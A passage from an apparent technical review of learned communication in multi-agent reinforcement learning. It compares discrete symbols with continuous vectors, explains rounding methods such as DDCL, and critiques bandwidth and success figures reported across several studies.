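| System | Success rate | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 13.8% | 0 |
| Messages on a fixed schedule | 26.5% | 850 |
| Full observations shared | 35.2% | 2,800 |
| Codebook and gate | 38.8% | 800 |

Full sharing gives agents at least as much information as the codebook system does, so the codebook system's lead must come from easier learning. A larger network raised full sharing to 36.1%, so part of that lead came from network size.

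Another experiment suggests that the remaining lead came more from sending messages less often than from using the codebook. The standard system subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each message and adds a training penalty for opening the gate. When Farooq and Iqbal removed both penalties, success fell to 35.2%, the same as with full sharing, and traffic rose to 2,891 bits.

The traffic figures are also hard to reconcile. At 4 bits per message, 2,891 bits make about 723 messages, or 181 per agent. If each agent sends at most one message per step, an episode must last at least 181 steps. Over that many steps, 2,800 bits would give each agent fewer than 4 bits per step to describe the 25 squares it sees. Full sharing probably used many more bits, in which case the codebook system saved more than the reported 71%.

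## Discrete signals, continuous vectors and joint control on the same tasks

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, trained simulated cars to cross a road junction with no communication, with discrete symbols, with continuous vectors, or under a single controller that received every car's observations. The cars that communicated with continuous vectors did best by a wide margin. The single controller sometimes did worse than cars that could not communicate, even though the best possible joint policy is at least as good as any other.

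### CommNet and its rivals

In CommNet, the system with vectors, each agent j encodes its observation as a vector hⱼ, its hidden state. The agents then update their hidden states in rounds:

hⱼⁱ⁺¹ = fⁱ(hⱼⁱ, cⱼⁱ)

cⱼⁱ⁺¹ = (1 / (J − 1)) Σ hₖⁱ⁺¹, summed over the other agents k.

Here i is the round, J is the number of agents, cⱼ is the message that agent j receives, and fⁱ is a small neural network with the same weights for every agent. If three cars had hidden states of 0.2, 0.8 and −0.4, the first would receive the average of the other two, 0.2. After the last round, an output layer turns each hidden state into action probabilities. Every step before the choice of action is differentiable, so the gradient passes between agents.

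In the version with symbols, each agent's network computes a probability for every symbol and samples one from these probabilities. The other agents receive a list of the symbols sent, which is the same whether one car or three sent a given symbol. Sampling blocks the gradient, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained the symbols as extra actions by policy gradient, much as RIAL learns signals from reward. They do not give the number of symbols.

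The joint controller is a fully connected network that takes in all the agents' encoded observations at once and has a separate output for each agent's action.

### Cars at a junction

In the main task, up to ten cars cross a four-way junction on a 14-by-14 grid. Each car follows one of three routes, sees only the squares next to it, and either moves forward or brakes at each step. The team loses 10 points for a collision and a small amount for time spent on the road. An episode lasts 40 steps and counts as a failure if any cars collide. Each arrangement had five training runs of about 8.6 million episodes.

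Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried a feedforward network with no memory, a simple recurrent network, and an LSTM, which is a recurrent network that retains information for longer. The table gives failure rates in percent, with standard deviations across runs.

| Network | No communication | Joint controller | Symbols | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20.6 ± 14.1 | 12.5 ± 4.4 | 15.8 ± 9.3 | 2.2 ± 0.6 |
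| Recurrent | 19.5 ± 4.5 | 34.8 ± 19.7 | 15.2 ± 2.1 | 7.6 ± 1.4 |
| LSTM | 9.4 ± 5.6 | 4.8 ± 2.4 | 8.4 ± 3.4 | 1.6 ± 1.0 |

CommNet's lead is much larger than the variation between its runs. Symbols reduced failures by one to five percentage points, which is too little to be sure of with five runs.

Symbols did much better on an easier junction of two one-way roads with up to five cars, where they cut the failure rate from 15.8% without communication to 1.1%, close to CommNet's 0.3%. On a harder map with four connected junctions and up to 20 cars, the failure rate was 28.2% with symbols, 26.9% without communication and 22.5% with CommNet.

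In a second task, five agents fought five scripted opponents. CommNet won between 44% and 50% of the battles, depending on the network, and silent agents won between 34% and 44%. With LSTMs, agents using symbols won 46.4% and CommNet won 49.5%, but CommNet's standard deviation was 12.6, so the difference is not evidence that vectors were better. The joint controller won only 17.7%, 2.9% and 19.6% with the three networks.

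### Why a controller that sees everything can lose

The joint controller, a fully connected network, could have computed exactly what CommNet did. Suppose ten cars each have a hidden state of 50 numbers, the size used in these experiments, and we join these states into one list of 500. In its simplest form, a round of CommNet multiplies this list by a 500-by-500 matrix and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The matrix is made of 50-by-50 blocks, with one block repeated along the diagonal and another repeated everywhere else. The joint controller can use any 500-by-500 matrix, including this one. For a fixed number of agents, its best weights are therefore at least as good as CommNet's, and its lower score must come from training.

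CommNet learns two blocks, or 5,000 weights, for each round, compared with 250,000 for the joint controller. All the cars share CommNet's weights, so each car's experience improves them for the others. If CommNet learns that one car should brake for another, that applies to any pair in the same position. The joint controller has a fixed place in its input for each car, so it has to learn separately how the car in place 3 should react to the car in place 7 and how the car in place 7 should react to the car in place 3.

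The controller chose each car's action through a separate output, so it never had to compare all 1,024 joint actions possible for ten cars with two actions each. The number of joint actions therefore does not explain this result.

Other joint controllers must learn about combinations of actions. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, isolated this difficulty by giving every agent the same information. Two predators hunted two prey on a grid, and every agent knew all four positions. An independent predator learned five values for each state, one per move, while a joint learner had 25 to learn, one for each pair of moves.

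At first, each predator with a joint table chose its move by averaging over what its partner might do, and the prey used their tables in the same way. On an 8-by-8 grid, joint learners did worse than independent ones in all 24 comparisons. Atif and colleagues then let the two predators take the best-rated pair of moves, as a true joint controller would. On a 5-by-5 grid with fast prey and unlimited stamina, this cut the time for two captures from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On the larger grid it made the predators 6% to 15% slower, and in 80% to 94% of visits the team had never tried the pair it rated best. Untried moves start with an attractive value of zero, so the team was often experimenting when it was supposed to use what it had learned.

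Longer training does not always help. When Atif and colleagues trained agents five times longer on the small grid, the gap between independent learners and joint learners that averaged over their partners roughly doubled. Joint control was also less useful here than it would be in a task that requires two predators, because a single predator could catch prey alone.

Joint control does have an advantage when the joint policy is close to optimal. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) studied maintenance of four-component systems, which are small enough for a planning algorithm to find a near-optimal central policy. Decentralized learners fell short of that policy by 0.3% on average when all four components had to work. When only one had to work, the average shortfall was 10.3%, and the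 best learner's was 6.3%. In the second case, the agents have to coordinate which components to maintain.

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a fully centralized policy as an upper bound. The score of a trained joint controller is only an estimate of that bound, and on the junction and battle tasks the estimate was far too low.

### Too few symbols or poor training

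The results with symbols at the junction may have been weak because the symbols carried too little information, or because policy gradient failed to find a good code. The results from the easy junction don't show which. Policy gradient found a good code there and symbols were enough, but there was also less to communicate because there were fewer cars.

CommNet's messages offer weak evidence that capacity was not the main problem. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues plotted them, most were close to zero and others formed distinct clusters. In tests with two cars, a car sent vectors from a given cluster at one or two particular places, and the other car tended to brake where a collision was possible. A few symbols could convey which cluster a message belongs to. But the plot reduced each vector to two dimensions, so it may have hidden useful differences within clusters.

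Carmeli and colleagues, whose rounding method is described earlier, provide much stronger evidence that training can be at fault. They trained the sender and receiver with gradients from the correct answer, without reinforcement learning. The table gives the receiver's accuracy in each game at picking the target from the largest number of candidates. The first three columns are for one-word messages, and the last is for messages of six Gumbel-softmax symbols.

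| Game and candidates | Continuous | Rounded | One symbol | Six symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (10,000) | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.152 |
| Images (100) | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.132 | 0.033 |
| Sentences (77) | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.035 | 0.068 |
| Topics of sentences (77) | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.258 | 0.460 |

Rounded messages are discrete, and they did as well as continuous ones in every game. Each message had 100 numbers with ten possible levels, so it could carry up to 332 bits, while a single symbol from an alphabet of 50 or 100 could carry at most 6.6 bits. The table alone therefore cannot show whether rounded messages and single symbols performed differently because of capacity or training.

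In the object game, the best code with 100 symbols would divide the 10,000 objects into 100 equal groups. When all the objects are candidates, the receiver can only guess within a group of 100, so it would succeed 1% of the time. The trained agents succeeded 0.8% of the time, so the channel's capacity was the limit. With only 100 candidates, the same code would succeed about 64% of the time, because the target would often be the only candidate from its group. The trained agents succeeded only 18% of the time, a shortfall that limited capacity cannot explain.

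With six symbols from an alphabet of ten, the sender had a million possible messages, enough for 100 per object. Accuracy with all 10,000 candidates was still only 0.152, with a standard deviation of 0.110 across the three runs, while rounded messages scored 1.000 every time.

The topic game is the clearest case. It has 77 topics, so 100 symbols are enough to name each one. In the test, however, the trained sender used only 20 symbols. With 20 messages, the receiver could name at most 20 topics, or 26% of the total, and its accuracy was 25.8%. In another version, the sender used ten numbers, each rounded to one of two levels. This channel carries 10 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for the alphabet of 100, and accuracy reached 91%. Both channels were discrete and had room for every topic, so the difference must have come mainly from how the agents learned to use them.

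*Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared two ways of learning messages in a simple cooperative task. Agents that treated messages as actions learned to cooperate, but they learned more slowly and ended with lower rewards than agents that learned messages by modelling their observations.

Some comparisons leave out reward-trained messages. *CtD* (2026) omits them for games like those of Carmeli and colleagues because earlier work had found such messages inferior. That may be reasonable for those games, but Chauhan and Bera's robot arms, which all used the same four symbols, did best when they learned the symbols from reward.

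### Small vocabularies in team tasks

*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used one system for both continuous and discrete messages. Each agent's network computes a list of scores, which the agent broadcasts directly in continuous mode. In discrete mode, it broadcasts either the symbol with the highest score or a string of bits. The receiver adds up the messages, giving more weight to senders that seem relevant. Each condition had five training runs.

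The first task was a lever game from the CommNet paper. Five agents drawn from a larger pool each pull one of five levers, and the score is the share of levers pulled by at least one agent. Agents know only their own ID number. Random choices score 0.67 on average. In the original experiment, CommNet scored 0.94 when it learned from reward, while agents without communication scored 0.59.

Li and colleagues used pools of 20 and 100 participants. Continuous messages scored highest at every length, followed by strings of 32 bits. They attribute the lower scores of discrete messages to limited capacity, but an alphabet of 128 symbols is large enough to give each of the 100 participants its own symbol. Every agent would then know who else was in the round, and the five could take the levers in order of ID number for a perfect score. The shortfall with 128 symbols must therefore be a learning problem.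 Scores fell further with alphabets larger than 128, although adding symbols cannot make the best possible code worse.

The second task was a hunt on a seven-by-seven grid, in which four predators could see nearby prey but not each other. The predators earned 10 points for a catch, which required at least two of them, and lost half a point when one tried alone. Every discrete format did far better than no communication, and 32-bit strings matched continuous messages, which did best.

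In the third task, three two-legged robots carried a long package. Li and colleagues removed each robot's information about its neighbours, so the robots could get it only through messages. Single symbols did about as well as continuous messages and worked best with an alphabet of 32, or five bits per message. An alphabet of 256 did worse than no communication. Bit strings did worse than single symbols, and their results worsened as they got longer. Among continuous messages, those of 16 numbers did best and those of four did poorly.

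These results support the claim that a small vocabulary can be enough, but the discrete agents could also pass information without using symbols. A receiver weights each sender by comparing its own encoded observation with the sender's. These weights are real numbers that depend on what teammates observe, and they are a direct input to each agent's policy. When Li and colleagues gave every sender equal weight in the hunting task, performance fell much more with discrete messages than with continuous ones. Li and colleagues suggest that continuous messages can make up for the missing weights, but the same result would follow if the discrete agents had been relying on the weights to carry information.

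Training also differed between discrete and continuous messages. Choosing the highest-scoring symbol blocks the gradient from the receiver, so Li and colleagues fed each agent's scores into its own policy. In discrete mode, the part of the network that chose the symbol therefore learned from how useful its scores were to the sender. In continuous mode, that part could also learn from the receivers' errors.

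### A human chooses the messages

Li and colleagues also tested whether a person could take over sending the messages. They used the hunting task with four-bit messages, which allow 16 signals. First they collected observations from trained agents and arranged them on a two-dimensional map, with similar observations close together. They coloured and labelled each point with the message the agent had sent. Agents tended to send the same message for observations in the same cluster.

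During the trial, the system placed one predator's current observation on the map, and the person used the nearby points to choose the message that seemed most likely. The predator still chose its own movements, and the other three chose their own messages. The team did slightly worse than when all four predators chose their messages, but better than when one sent random messages.

The person played only 20 episodes, compared with 200 for each of the other conditions, so the size of these differences is uncertain. The trial shows that someone with a map can imitate the agents' code, but the person did not have to know what any signal meant or work out what teammates needed. The trial also did not test continuous messages, although a person could have used the same kind of map to send the average vector of the nearest cluster.

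### Recent comparisons

Symbols and vectors also performed similarly in more recent work. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained drones to capture three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. In the main comparison, drones that sent one of 128 symbols (at most seven bits) from a learned codebook succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 71.8% for TarMAC and 70.2% for CommNet, which both sent vectors of 64 numbers. With five runs and a standard deviation of 1.7 points for the symbols, the three systems were roughly level.

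The success rates call for some caution. Mission success in this task means capturing all three targets, but the drones using symbols did so in only 48.2% of episodes in a separate test.

Farooq and Iqbal mainly wanted to check the drones' safety. They trained decision trees to copy each policy and used software to calculate the probability of events such as collisions. The trees chose the same action as the original policy 97.9% of the time with symbols, compared with 86.3% for TarMAC and 84.7% for CommNet. The checks took 52 minutes with symbols and about three hours with vectors. The software accepts only a finite number of states, so Farooq and Iqbal had to group the vectors into 128 clusters first. Other verification tools might narrow the gap.

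Splitting a message into several symbols can also change the results, even when the number of possible messages stays the same. Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, trained two senders to describe videos of balls with different elasticity and friction. A receiver had to say which ball had more of each property. A message was either one symbol from an alphabet of 25 or two symbols from an alphabet of five, which also gives 25 possible messages. Both versions used Gumbel-softmax training. On combinations of properties that the agents had not met in training, accuracy was 71.2% with one symbol and about 77.7% with two. With two symbols, a sender can use one for elasticity and the other for friction, and senders learned to do this in about half the runs.

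Results with vectors vary just as much. Canesse and colleagues gave five systems the same bandwidth of 64 numbers and tested them on versions of the traffic junction in which cars could see nothing around them. On the easy version, CommNet succeeded in 31.2% of episodes, TarMAC in 65.5%, the transformer-based CommFormer in 84.5%, IC3Net (a successor to CommNet) in 85.8% and SLIM in 99.3%. These differences were far larger than the 2016 differences between symbols and vectors. The setup also matters a lot. CommNet failed in just 0.3% of episodes on the easy junction in 2016, when cars could see the squares next to them.

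### What each comparison held equal

A fair test of symbols against vectors would keep everything except the message format the same. None of these experiments does so completely.

| Comparison | Capacity | Gradient through the message | Delay | Network size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues: symbols, vectors | Not equal; number of symbols unreported | Vectors only | Equal | Same hidden size |
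| Sukhbaatar and colleagues: joint controller, vectors | Both unrestricted by symbols | Both | Equal | Joint controller much larger |
| Carmeli and colleagues: rounded, continuous | 332 bits per word against 100 real numbers | Both | Equal | Equal |
| Li and colleagues: symbols, vectors | Varied, with real-valued weights in both | Vectors only | Equal | Nearly equal |
| Farooq and Iqbal: symbols, vectors | 7 bits against 64 real numbers | Both, estimated for symbols | Unreported | Unreported |
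| Kaszyński: one symbol, two symbols | Equal, 25 messages | Both | Equal | Nearly equal |
| Canesse and colleagues: five vector systems | Equal, 64 numbers | All | Not equal | Not equal |

Symbols and vectors are hard to compare at equal capacity. A vector restricted to two bits is a choice among four messages, the same as a symbol from an alphabet of four, so the comparison only tests how well different training methods find a good code for that channel. Comparing symbols with unrestricted vectors is still useful for choosing a complete system, as long as the environment allows agents to send such vectors.

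Wittner reviewed 29 publications on communication methods and found no method that was best for every problem. Wittner calls for standard benchmarks that also measure drawbacks such as communication overhead.

### Language models that exchange hidden states

Language-model agents usually communicate in text, which is discrete but has a large vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a 100-token message can carry up to about 1,660 bits. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys systems that pass internal vectors between models instead. One of them, from *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), uses a trained adapter to help the receiver interpret the sender's hidden states. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts hidden states with a formula that needs no training, and it had the best or joint-best score in 22 of 26 combinations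 of model and task. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports a 14.6% gain for LatentMAS, which also needs no training. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the receiver uses the content of such a message by splitting the two facts needed to answer a question between two models. Accuracy was 80.8% with the right hidden message and 46.8% with one from a different question. These gains are weak evidence about channels with four or five symbols, because text can already carry far more information than those channels and the models learned to use text long before they had to work together.

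## How performance changes as messages get smaller

A speaker can shrink a message made of real numbers by rounding each number more coarsely or by sending fewer numbers. Researchers have often used one of these methods to cut traffic by a factor of ten or more with little loss of performance. But most of their smallest messages are still much larger than the 2 bits needed to send one signal chosen from four.

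### Rounding with shared noise

Differentiable discrete communication learning (DDCL) lets a speaker send whole numbers while the gradient passes as if the speaker had sent real numbers. Freed and colleagues introduced the method in 2020, and Kapoor and colleagues extended it in 2025.

Suppose the speaker's network outputs z = 0.37, and the rounding bins are δ = 0.25 wide. Both agents run the same random number generator from the same seed, so both know the noise for this step, ε = 0.05, which is drawn uniformly between −δ/2 and δ/2.

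1. The speaker adds the noise: z′ = 0.37 + 0.05 = 0.42.
2. It finds the bin that contains the result, m = ⌊0.42 / 0.25⌋ = 1, and sends the number 1.
3. The listener takes the centre of bin 1, which is (1 + ½) × 0.25 = 0.375.
4. It subtracts the noise and gets ẑ = 0.375 − 0.05 = 0.325.

The listener's reconstruction is 0.045 too low. This error is the distance between z′ and the centre of its bin, because both agents used the same noise and it cancels out. With z = 0.37, z′ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.245 to 0.495. This range covers the last 0.005 of bin 0 and all of bin 1 except its last 0.005, so z′ is equally likely to land at any position within a bin. The same is true for every z, because the noise is exactly one bin wide.

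The listener therefore receives

ẑ = z + e,

where e is random noise between −0.125 and 0.125 that does not depend on z. Raising z by a small amount raises ẑ by the same amount, so the slope is exactly 1. Straight-through rounding also uses a slope of 1, but there it is only an approximation.

The listener has to subtract the noise, because otherwise the error would depend on z. If the listener used the bin centre alone, it would always recover an output of 0.375 exactly, but its estimate of an output of 0.25 would always be 0.125 too high or too low.

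In an appendix, Kapoor and colleagues write the rounding step with an extra ½, which would give message 2 and a reconstruction of 0.575 in this example. Their proof uses the formula without the ½.

The agents use the same procedure after training, so the listener keeps receiving the same kind of messages. This requires the agents to keep their random number generators synchronized. Kapoor and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation and have not tested what happens when the generators fall out of sync.

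### A penalty for long messages

In the 2020 version, z had to lie between 0 and 1, which limited the number of possible messages. Kapoor and colleagues removed this limit, so m can be any positive or negative whole number. They added a penalty for length to keep messages short.

They first put the possible messages in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, counting from zero. Message m is then at position 2|m| or just before it, and writing down position k takes about log₂(k + 1) bits. If the average size of m is |z|/δ, the expected length is at most

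log₂(2|z|/δ + 1).

For z = 0.37 and δ = 0.25, the penalty is log₂ 3.96, or about 2 bits. The training objective includes the sum of this penalty over every number in every message, multiplied by a weight λ. Because the penalty falls smoothly as z approaches zero, gradient descent can train the speaker's network to use outputs near zero for the information it sends most often.

The formula is only approximate for small outputs. At z = 0 the penalty is zero, but the noise makes the message 0 or −1 with equal probability, and −1 takes one bit. The formula also leaves out any bits the listener needs to tell where one number ends and the next begins.

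### Channels with unknown errors

Real channels sometimes corrupt messages. If a channel turns 0s into 1s more often than 1s into 0s, messages with many 0s contain more errors. Changing z then changes the error in a way the training algorithm cannot calculate, so the slope is no longer known.

Freed and colleagues solve this by scrambling the messages. Before each transmission, the speaker swaps each possible message for another using a random list that the listener also has, and the listener reverses the swap when the message arrives. A corrupted message is then equally likely to become any of the other messages.

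The method also places the speaker's output on a circle, where every output has the same surroundings. On a line, an error could only lower an output near the top of the range, so the error would still depend on z. On the circle, the channel rotates the output by a random angle, and the gradient can pass through this rotation even if the error rate is unknown.

They tested this on the path-finding task in which each of two robots sees only its partner's goal. Learning from reward alone had failed on this task once the channel flipped bits. Each message had ten parts of four bits (16 levels) each, or 40 bits in total. At the error rates in this test, about 27% of the parts arrive wrong, and only about 4% of messages arrive intact. Despite these errors, the robots still learned the task, though more slowly and with a worse final result than without errors.

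In the second task, the robots searched for their goals and could see a goal only from a neighbouring square. The channel flipped 2% of the 0s and 1% of the 1s, so more than half of the messages arrived intact, yet neither method learned reliably. This task was harder even without errors. Robots with 40-bit messages did better than robots that sent no messages, but settled on a worse solution than robots that sent real numbers. Freed and colleagues suspect that 16 levels were too coarse.

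These tests do not show how much the scrambling contributed, because the only comparison in the noisy channel was with learning from reward. In the experiments by Vanneste and colleagues, several gradient methods still worked without scrambling when bits were flipped, but those errors did not depend on the message.

### How few bits the robots needed

Freed and colleagues also varied message size in the path-finding task. Identifying which of the 100 possible squares holds the goal takes about 6.6 bits.

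| Message | Bits | Result compared with real numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 parts with 16, 8 or 4 levels | 40, 30 or 20 | About the same |
| 10 parts with 2 levels | 10 | Slightly worse |
| 5 parts with 2 levels | 5 | Slightly worse |
| 2 parts with 2 levels | 2 | Far worse |

Five bits allow only 32 messages, so each message must cover about three squares on average. The loss may be small because the speaker sends a new message at every step. The noise also changes at every step, so the same goal can produce different messages whose reconstructions average out to the speaker's intended output. Even a robot without memory would then tend to move in the right direction. With two bits, a message can narrow the goal down only to about 25 squares.

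### Six goals on a grid

Kapoor and colleagues studied how a speaker distributes its bits when some messages are more common than others. The speaker saw the goal's coordinates on an eight-by-eight grid, and the listener had to walk to the goal. The goal was always on one of six squares, with probabilities of 51.5%, 25.8%, 12.9%, 6.4%, 3.1% and 0.3%.

With λ = 0.004, the team always succeeded. The speaker used an average of 0.25 bits for the most common goal and 15.98 bits for the rarest. The average message length was 4.75 bits, compared with the goals' entropy of 1.81 bits, the lowest average an ideal code could reach.

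Kapoor and colleagues point out that a fixed code for all 64 squares would need 6 bits, 24 times as many as the speaker uses for the most common goal. But the goal only ever appears on six squares, so a fixed code needs just 3 bits, which is less than the speaker's average of 4.75. A simple variable-length code, with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 bits for the six goals, would average 1.84 bits.

The rarest goal accounts for little of the excess because it appears so seldom that its 16 bits add only 0.05 to the average. The most common goal adds about 0.13, so the four goals in between must account for nearly all the rest, at more than 9 bits each. Kapoor and colleagues suggest three causes: the penalty is only an upper limit on the length, it ties length to the size of z instead of to probability, and the speaker gets little practice with rare goals. They propose an entropy-based penalty as a next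 step.

As λ increased, the team sent fewer bits, at first without succeeding less often. With λ = 0.00001, it used about 110 bits per episode and almost always succeeded. With λ = 0.0005, it used 90 bits and succeeded every time. With λ = 0.008, it used only a few bits, and success fell to about 55%. A team that sent no messages could reach 51.5% by always walking to the most common goal, so the few remaining bits helped very little.

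### Savings on larger tasks

Kapoor and colleagues then added DDCL to four existing communication systems and to a plain transformer trained with MAPPO, a common multi-agent algorithm, and compared each with its original version, which sends 32-bit numbers. In the hard version of Traffic Junction, 20 cars must cross without colliding. In the hard version of Predator-Prey, ten predators must reach the prey's square at the same time. The table shows the change in success rate relative to the original version, with 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

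| System | Traffic Junction: bits cut by a factor of | Change in success | Predator-Prey: bits cut by a factor of | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 37 | +6.0% (0.1 to 13.4) | 25 | +4.2% (−17.2 to 28.8) |
| TarMAC | 12 | −5.8% (−10.7 to −0.6) | 17 | +49.9% (−3.2 to 98.5) |
| GA-Comm | 10 | −10.1% (−17.9 to 0.3) | 13 | −0.8% (−19.3 to 27.2) |
| MAGIC | 19 | +0.8% (−9.8 to 12.1) | 10 | +13.8% (−7.5 to 47.8) |
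| Transformer | 182,000 | 0.0% (−0.2 to 0.2) | 7,600 | −9.7% (−11.7 to −8.4) |

The reductions in traffic are large and consistent. Whether success rose or fell is mostly unclear, apart from one clear gain and two clear losses. In the medium versions of both tasks, traffic fell by a factor of at least ten in every system, and no change in success was statistically significant.

In Traffic Junction, the transformer's success rate did not change when its communication was cut by a factor of 182,000, which leaves about one bit for every 5,700 numbers that the original system sent. The cars had practically stopped communicating, so the most likely explanation is that this system did not need its channel in this task, where cars can see their immediate surroundings. A test with the channel switched off would settle the question, but the comparison did not include one.

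Kapoor and colleagues also compared DDCL with fixed rounding to 4, 8 or 16 bits per number, trained with straight-through gradients. DDCL's best result was with MAGIC in hard Predator-Prey, where it sent about as many bits as 4-bit rounding but succeeded more than two and a half times as often. GA-Comm also did clearly better in that task with DDCL than with 4-bit or 8-bit rounding.

In other tests, fixed rounding did at least as well as DDCL. In hard Traffic Junction, TarMAC's success rate was about 7% lower with DDCL than with 4-bit rounding, and the transformer did equally well with either. In hard Predator-Prey, IC3Net and TarMAC had higher average success with 8-bit rounding than with DDCL, though the differences were within the margin of error.

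These tests also used a fairly weak form of fixed rounding, which spaced its levels evenly between the smallest and largest values in the whole batch of messages. If most values lie between −1 and 1 but one is 15, 4-bit rounding places its 16 levels more than 1 apart, so most of the values round to the same two or three levels.

Some of the traffic figures are puzzling too. They imply that in hard Traffic Junction, TarMAC sent about 17 times as many bits with 8-bit numbers as with 32-bit numbers. Rounding cannot cause this, so something else must have changed between the two versions. The reported average gain for IC3Net in a football simulation was 467%, which is outside the confidence interval of 12% to 428%.

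### Fewer numbers per message

Canesse and colleagues reduced the number of values in each message instead of rounding them. They define an agent's bandwidth budget β by

σ × k × d ≤ β,

where σ is the share of the team that receives the message, k is the number of communication rounds per step, and d is the number of real values in the message. For example, an agent that sends 16 numbers to half the team in each of two rounds uses a budget of 0.5 × 2 × 16 = 16.

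In older designs such as CommNet, each agent sends the same hidden state it uses to choose its action, so shrinking the message also weakens the policy. If the message shrinks from 64 numbers to four, the agent has only four numbers to represent everything it knows, including its own position and route. A drop in performance could come from the smaller message, the weaker policy or both.

In SLIM, the message can shrink to a single number while the policy's hidden layers keep their 128 units. Each agent encodes its observation in a large internal vector, and a separate part of the network compresses this vector into a message. The policy receives the full internal vector along with a summary of the messages from teammates.

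With a budget of 64, SLIM had the best average score in every task.

| System | Predator-Prey, easy (steps) | Predator-Prey, medium (steps) | Traffic Junction, medium (success) | Navigation (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 5.68 | 24.78 | 77.0% | 0.49 |
| IC3Net | 6.10 | 20.14 | 80.6% | 0.28 |
| TarMAC | 6.18 | 17.86 | 71.0% | 0.64 |
| CommFormer | 5.00 | 14.06 | 96.0% | did not converge |
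| SLIM | 4.97 | 12.57 | 97.2% | 0.81 |

Canesse and colleagues tested SLIM and other systems with message budgets as small as 1. In Predator-Prey, where fewer steps are better, an eightfold cut to a budget of 8 added at most about half a step, and SLIM needed 5.01 steps in the easy version and 13.1 in the medium one. In Traffic Junction, SLIM's performance fell slightly at the smallest budgets, while most of the other systems got much worse. TarMAC's performance fell less in Navigation, where agents steer towards their own goals without seeing each other.

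Canesse and colleagues attribute SLIM's robustness to the separation of message and policy, but TarMAC also separates them and still did badly with small messages in the other tasks. Unlike TarMAC, SLIM delivers messages within the same step and, in some tasks, stores all past messages for later use. With a budget of 8, storing past messages cut the time in medium Predator-Prey from 14.3 steps to 13.1. Making SLIM's policy work from the compressed message would test the explanation directly.

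### Small vectors in StarCraft

The loss from shrinking a vector also depends on how many teammates an agent hears from. In *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) reduced messages from 30% to 5% of the size of an agent's observation in StarCraft battles. Win rates fell, and fell further when each agent communicated with only some of its teammates. With fewer connections, each message has to carry more of what the team needs.

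Duan and colleagues then added random noise to the messages during training and penalized messages that differed much from pure noise, which pushes the network to keep only what helps the team. With messages at 5% of the observation size, teams won 91.6% of battles on one map, compared with 86.8% for the ordinary system at 30%. On another map, the figures were 84.1% and 78.8%. The advantage depends on how the penalty is tuned, and some settings brought the win rate on the first map back down to 86.8%. When every agent could communicate with all the others, the method helped by at most two percentage points.

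StarCraft is also a weak test of communication. Kapoor and colleagues left it out of their experiments because teams can win many of its battles without exchanging messages.

Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, shortened messages with the discrete cosine transform, a standard tool for compressing signals. In their system, MARC, each message has ten real numbers, and an extra training term rewards messages that help predict an agent's next observation. The transform rewrites the ten numbers as a sum of ten waves, from slow to fast. The sender transmits only some of the wave sizes, and the receiver rebuilds an approximate message from these.

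Pina and colleagues removed 20% to 80% of each message. Performance fell as compression increased, but the agents still learned, and in one StarCraft task they did much better than agents without communication. The transform may not have been essential to this result. Keeping two of ten wave sizes leaves two numbers, and a network that trains with the compression in place could just as well learn to send two numbers directly. The experiments did not compare the two methods.

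In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model designs the agents' communication protocol. Performance remained good with smaller messages, but in a harder StarCraft scenario too much compression slowed learning.

A channel may also cut off a message partway through. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* trains agents to put the most useful information first. The network produces a 32-number message one number at a time, each depending on the earlier ones. Training penalizes any fall in the team's estimated return when only the first part arrives. In a task where robots inspect objects, this method did best of the methods compared when bandwidth was lowered.

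### One number is still a large message

A budget of β = 1 allows one number, but a 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values and has as many bits as 16 signals that are each one of four symbols. The smallest messages in the tests of SLIM were therefore far larger than those of a typical built-in channel. A MARC message compressed to two such numbers takes up 64 bits. Canesse and colleagues acknowledge that β does not account for how precisely the channel transmits each number.

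Trained networks do not necessarily use this capacity. In *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels*, four agents each see a quarter of a handwritten digit, send one message to the others, and then name the digit. They were right 82% of the time without communication, 93% with one real number per message, 96% with two numbers, and 97% when they could send up to four bits.

Four-bit messages did better than messages of one 32-bit number largely because of how agents combined them. Each agent averaged the messages it received, which reduced several one-number messages to a single number but several four-bit messages to four separate averages. Counting the real numbers in a message is therefore a poor guide to how much information agents exchange.

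### Choosing a size on a crowded channel

The same study examined a channel where large messages interfere with each other. The channel has a fixed number of slots per step, and a four-bit message takes up four slots. Each message starts at a random position. If two messages overlap, both are lost.

Suppose all four agents share a channel with eight slots. One-bit messages have eight possible positions, so each arrives with probability (7/8)³, or 67%. Two-bit messages arrive 42% of the time and four-bit messages 12.5% of the time. On average, the channel delivers 2.7 bits per step with one-bit messages, 3.4 with two-bit messages and 2 with four-bit messages, so doubling the message size from two bits to four reduces the information delivered.

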